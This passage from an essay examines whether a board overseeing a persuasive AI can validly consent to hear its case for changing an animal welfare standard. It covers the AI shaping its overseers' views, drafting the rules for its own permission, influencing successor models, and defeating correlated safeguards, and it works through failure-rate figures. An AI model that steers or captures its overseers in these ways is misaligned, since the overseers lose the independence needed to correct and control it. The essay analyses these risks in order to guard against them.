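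Before voting on a new standard, the board could still give outsiders a chance to respond by publishing the AI's reports and the record of the hearing, then allowing farmers, customers and animal welfare groups two months to comment. Many of them will have had no contact with the AI, so their comments would also help show whether its arguments hold up without its help. A company might object that parts of the record are confidential, as Anthropic did when the parliamentary committee asked about METR's report, so the board and the company should agree before the hearing on what the board will publish. If the company refuses to release enough for outsiders to see how the members changed their minds, the board can still hear the AI but should not change its standard.

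## Judging whether any procedure escapes the circle

Suppose the board adopted its seven steps on the advice of a working group that used the AI to draft them. Nobody meant any harm, and the steps may be good, but the AI has helped write the rules for getting permission from its own overseers. If the board asks an outside committee to approve the rules, someone has to choose the committee and decide how it will work. This is a regress, because the board must choose a procedure for valid consent, and that choice may also need valid consent.

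### How the circle comes back

AI companies already do something similar with their models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic promises to work with Claude to update the norms it is trained on and to seek its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude also uses the document to write training material for future models, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still sets the norms, and a model may notice problems that people miss. But if people regularly adopt a model's suggestions, it has some say in the rules for its successors.

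In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar calls this problem "hard mode". He first asks how a strong party and a weak one could make a truly joint decision. He then asks how they could work out the answer together when they start unequal, and leaves the question open.

The AI can also persuade the people who are supposed to stand between it and the board. An adviser might prepare for his meetings by asking the AI to explain its case. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that an AI's reasoned justifications can shape people's moral judgments because a reasoning AI seems purely cognitive and unbiased. A second AI could check the adviser's work, but capable models often share mistakes, so it may mark a wrong answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this when models graded one another.

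Finally, AI may already have changed the overseers who use it every day before anyone asks them for anything. The biased writing assistants that Teng and colleagues mention shifted people's attitudes despite a warning. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author of the study on those assistants, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that debriefing people afterwards did not reduce the shift either.

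The researchers deliberately biased those assistants, and the board's AI may have no bias about animals. But if it does, using it to write emails and minutes may already have shifted members' views in the same direction, even if it has never sent them an argument.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

The problem is much older than AI. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asked how a people could get good laws. He thought that people should make their own laws, but that they often cannot see what is good for them and so need a lawgiver of extraordinary intelligence. The lawgiver's task is to change human nature by turning self-sufficient individuals into parts of a community. But people would appreciate his laws only if they already had the public spirit that the laws were meant to create, so, in Rousseau's words, "the effect would have to become the cause".

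Rousseau's lawgiver cannot force the people to accept his laws, and they would not understand his reasons. So he relies on an authority capable of "persuading without convincing", by saying that his laws come from the gods.

Rousseau limited the lawgiver's power. The lawgiver may only propose laws, and the people vote on them freely and cannot give up that right even if they want to. Rousseau also thought lawgivers should not rule. Lycurgus resigned the throne before he gave his country its laws, and most Greek towns had foreigners write theirs. Rousseau thought Rome came close to destruction when it gave the same people the power to write the laws and to rule.

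These limits keep the persuader from ruling, but he can still use his skill to sway the vote. Nobody forces people who vote for a law because they think a god wrote it, but they are still responding to the lawgiver's trick. Rousseau answered that anyone can bribe an oracle, but only wise laws last. Yet laws also shape the people who live under them, so a law may last because it has produced citizens who approve of it. The board's approval after a hearing has the same weakness.

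The board is better off than Rousseau's people in one respect, because its members can choose safeguards with the values they already have. They may not be able to appreciate the case for animals until they have heard it, but they don't have to care about animals to want an honest asker and a right to stop.

### Why more safeguards may not help

A board worried about the regress may want to add safeguards. Suppose it has an independent asker, an independent adviser and a review by members who had no contact with the AI. As an invented figure, suppose each of these fails to stop the AI's improper influence 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in

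0.20³ = 0.008

or 0.8 percent of cases. Now suppose that one time in ten, a common influence defeats all three together, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The figure becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20³ ≈ 0.107

or about 10.7 percent. More safeguards of the same kind cannot lower it below 10 percent, because the common influence defeats them too.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common influence 1 time in 10 | All fail, with a common influence 1 time in 20 |
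|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

With three safeguards in place, halving the common influence helps far more than doubling the number of safeguards.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about techniques for keeping AI from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions. They would therefore often favor research on a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons from the others.

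For the board, the common influence might be the AI's own reports, if the asker, the adviser and the reviewers have all read them for years. It might also be a company that pays all three, or a writing assistant they all use. The board can list what each of them reads, who pays them and what software they use, and look for anything that appears on every list.

It will still have trouble estimating how often a common influence defeats everything. Even engineers with good measurements can underestimate a danger. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that released helium much faster than the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The engineers could see the damage and revise their model, but a board that the AI has won over may not see any damage.

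### Breaking one path instead of every influence

The regress may set too high a standard for consent. Nobody makes decisions free of influence, and a member's view of animals may come partly from her grandmother, a novel and a butcher she liked. If such influences invalidated consent, no consent would be valid. Williams's test discredits acceptance only when somebody's power is the sole reason for it. The board therefore has to keep only the AI's persuasive skill from determining its consent.

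The marking guide in *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction, counting only distortion that the AI caused in that conversation. It excludes cases where the AI helped a user articulate values she already held, or where her doubts about her values came from other people, therapy or a religious community.

This makes the board's task finite. It only has to find out whether the asker's view of the hearing came from the AI, even though she may have learned from thousands of people.

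Some paths are hard to find, though, because they run through years of small remarks rather than one conversation. The AI may also have weakened a member's judgment without giving her a particular opinion. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their capacity for independent moral judgment. A member who has let the AI weigh every ethical question for five years might have no view about the hearing and still be easy to convince. Having someone else ask would not restore her judgment, and she might first need to practice deciding such questions without the AI.

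### Setting the rules before the persuader exists

The AI can't have influenced a rule that people made before the AI existed. California does not let young people in custody waive a talk with a lawyer, and the legislators who made that rule did not have to face each officer who would have liked a waiver. The board could likewise adopt its procedure before the company starts training the AI.

It should also do so at a quiet time. Rousseau thought that one of the surest ways to tell a lawgiver from a tyrant was by when he chose to make laws, because usurpers use public alarm to pass laws that people would never adopt when calm. If someone proposes during an emergency that the board skip the adviser just this once, the board has a reason to keep using the adviser.

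Early rules protect the board less if each AI helps to train the next one, because an earlier model may have helped to draft the rules and may have passed on its concern for animals to its successor. The rules also need interpreting. For example, it may be unclear whether a permission that covers farmed animals also covers wild fish caught to feed farmed salmon. The AI could greatly widen its permission by arguing about the meaning of "farmed", so the board should have someone other than the AI settle such disputes.

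Old rules also bind people who never agreed to them. In *Disconsents*, an article about the failures of consent in American law, Levinson and Pozen (2026) are unconvinced that the United States Constitution can draw its authority from ratification by propertied white men who died long ago. New board members could fairly raise the same objection to rules they inherited, so they need some way to change them. The AI could then influence those changes. The board can make this harder by having amendments take effect only after a year, and never while a request is pending.

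### Ending the chain in a rule

The regress arises only if every procedure for consent needs consent of its own, and some don't. A patient's right to refuse surgery doesn't depend on her having agreed to the rules of consent. Those rules are justified by reasons such as the importance of controlling one's own body. Similarly, the board can refuse to count the vote of a member who has not seen the adviser, because the rule requiring that meeting protects her decision whether or not she agreed to the rule.

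Levinson and Pozen go further and consider replacing consent altogether. They argue that the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent is mainly a means to other ends and keeps failing to achieve them. They suggest that data privacy law could rely almost entirely on requirements and prohibitions, and that this might protect privacy much better.

In the board's case, a rule can replace the members' consent when it limits the AI, but not when it gives the AI permission. Suppose a rule let the AI argue with the members whenever a panel of experts thought that doing so would benefit them. If the AI would wrong the members by arguing without their consent, the experts cannot give that consent for them. The chain can therefore end in rules about who asks, who advises and what is off limits, but the members must still consent themselves.

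The AI may also influence people's judgment of whether the reasons for a rule are good. A mistake in that judgment is easier to correct than a bad consent, which only the member can give, because anyone can examine the reasons, including people who have never had contact with the AI.

### Permission that people can challenge and undo

Kumar thinks consent involves more than one round of information and agreement followed by action. Respecting someone also means giving her recourse, as well as room to change her mind and to notice things she could not have anticipated. On this view, the legitimacy of the hearing depends partly on what the board can do after it says yes.

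*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) develops a similar idea for AI products that change over time. A user who accepts the terms today cannot know what the product will do later, so her consent cannot be fully informed. The article calls this radical ignorance. It argues that people face it in other settings too, and that their consent can still be valid if institutions protect their autonomy. The first trial of a new drug seems a good example. The volunteers can't know what the drug will do to them, but an ethics committee has approved the trial, doctors monitor them, and they can leave.

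The board's members are in a similar position, because nobody can tell them beforehand what it will be like to have changed their minds. The right to stop, the expiry date and the public record do for them what the ethics committee and the doctors do for the volunteers.

The institutional approach deals with ignorance, but the board also has to deal with influence. A drug that makes a volunteer ill does not usually make him want to stay in the trial, whereas a persuasive hearing may make members want to hear more, so the board can't rely on those members to complain. The members who stayed out of contact, and whoever appointed the board, also need the power to reopen the decision.

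Suppose people outside the hearing review the permission every year and catch half of the remaining mistakes each time. After three years, the 10.7 percent in the earlier example would fall to about 1.3 percent. But if the common influence also affects the reviewers, the figure would stay at about 10 percent.

Even a successful challenge would undo only part of the effect, because restoring the board's old standard would not restore its members' earlier views. Teng and colleagues note that people's conformity to others' views typically fades within about three days, whereas the shifts in their chatbot experiment lasted at least two weeks. Some practical effects are permanent too. A farmer who lost her contract because of the new standard may have sold her flock by the time the board changes it back.

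### Narrowing the gap in power

The other replies are meant to protect consent while leaving the AI as powerful as before. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to remove the difference in power. That would deal with the cause, but he doubts that anyone can remove the difference completely.

Levinson and Pozen reach a similar conclusion about consent in law. They think better disclosure and stricter rules may help a little but "do not go far enough", because they leave the inequality of power between the parties in place. Lawmakers could instead reduce the power of the stronger party, for example by curbing dominant technology companies, or increase that of the weaker party, for example by supporting labor unions.

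The board could reduce the AI's power by denying it access to members' files and past conversations, forbidding it to predict individual reactions, and requiring it to write one text for everyone. The board could also increase its own power by hiring researchers, consulting human experts on animals, and taking longer to decide.

Such measures can restrict individual choice. Levinson and Pozen call this a "consent–consent tradeoff". A union may need fees from workers who would rather not pay, so it strengthens the workers' collective consent partly by overriding some workers' individual consent. Allowing the AI to address the board only as a whole and in writing makes it harder for the AI to win members over one at a time, but it also prevents members who want a private conversation from agreeing to one.

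The board could go further and let a weaker AI present the case. This might be safer, but the stronger AI's argument may be worth hearing because neither the members nor a weaker AI would have thought of it. Dung and Mai discuss this kind of loss as a "safety tax", which can make people unwilling to choose the safer option.

The AI's persuasive power comes partly from what it knows about animals and partly from what it knows about the members. The board loses little if it takes away the knowledge about the members. The AI would still reason better than they do, but it would have to offer everyone the same argument without knowing which version would work best on whom.

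### The case for never arguing

Since none of these replies fully resolves the problem with the board's consent, a strict critic may conclude that the AI should not argue at all. Some critics have taken a similar view of consent between people. Karl Marx, whom Levinson and Pozen discuss, thought that a worker's free agreement to sell his labor was an illusion because he had to sell it to survive.

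The strict view is easier to accept in the AI's case than in the worker's. A worker may go hungry if nobody will hire him, but a board that refuses the hearing only misses an argument, which a person might be able to make instead. *The Ethics of Generative AI* holds that influence that bypasses reasoning or consent remains ethically problematic even when its goal is desirable. The board uses its values to notice mistakes, so if the AI changes those values for the worse, the members may never find out.

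But an AI that never argues still shapes values. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of bias in AI writing help, gives the example of a model that tends to write negatively about AI regulation. If many people used it, it could plausibly turn opinion against regulation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research suggesting that algorithms can contribute to polarization even if nobody designed them to change opinions. The board's AI has to decide whether to mention the animals in each supplier report, and leaving them out also affects what members think about. Blocking a legitimate change in people's values can wrong them too, as Ammann warned. If the board gives animals too little weight, the AI's silence may leave that error in place.

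This reply shows that the AI cannot avoid having some influence, but not that it may aim that influence at a conclusion it has chosen. People can decide what the ordinary reports contain, for instance by requiring every supplier report to give the number of animals as well as the price. They can also raise the moral question themselves.

Silence does the most harm if the AI has found a good argument that people would otherwise miss. The AI could then tell the board once, in a sentence that someone else has written, that it thinks the board may be making a moral mistake about animals. It could give the argument itself to outside philosophers, who would publish only what they could defend in their own words. The AI might persuade the philosophers too, but they don't oversee it, and their critics could answer them in public.

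The strict view seems right when nobody has measured the AI's persuasive skill, or when the board depends on the AI for nearly all its information. It is less convincing when the board has other sources and can keep the permission narrow.

### Enough independence for a small permission

To escape the circle completely, the board would need a procedure, an asker, an adviser and members that the AI had not influenced. A board that has worked with the AI for years can't meet that standard, but it may not have to. A surgeon can never be certain that a patient's husband didn't force her to consent. If the surgeon took reasonable care to find out, we don't blame him for operating. But if her husband did force her, the operation still wronged her, because taking care excuses the surgeon but doesn't make her consent valid.

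How much independence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. As another invented example, suppose that 10.7 percent of the permissions the board gives are bad. A good hearing is worth 1 unit to the board, and a bad four-week hearing costs it 2. The expected value is

0.893 × 1 − 0.107 × 2 ≈ 0.68

so the hearing is worth the risk. If the permission had no end date and let the AI argue about the board's own powers, a mistake might cost 20 units:

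0.893 × 1 − 0.107 × 20 ≈ −1.25

With these figures, the board should refuse if the harm from a mistake would be more than about eight times the benefit of a good hearing. It can therefore do more by limiting the permission than by adding another adviser who reads the same reports. The calculation covers only benefits and harms, and an 89 percent chance that consent is valid does not give the AI partial permission.

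The board should not allow even four weeks until it can name someone who helped choose the procedure, someone who asks for consent and someone who can reopen the decision, none of whom got their view of the hearing from the AI. It should also have looked for any influence these people share. If everyone the board can find already relies on the AI, it should refuse for now and have some of them work without the AI before anyone asks again.
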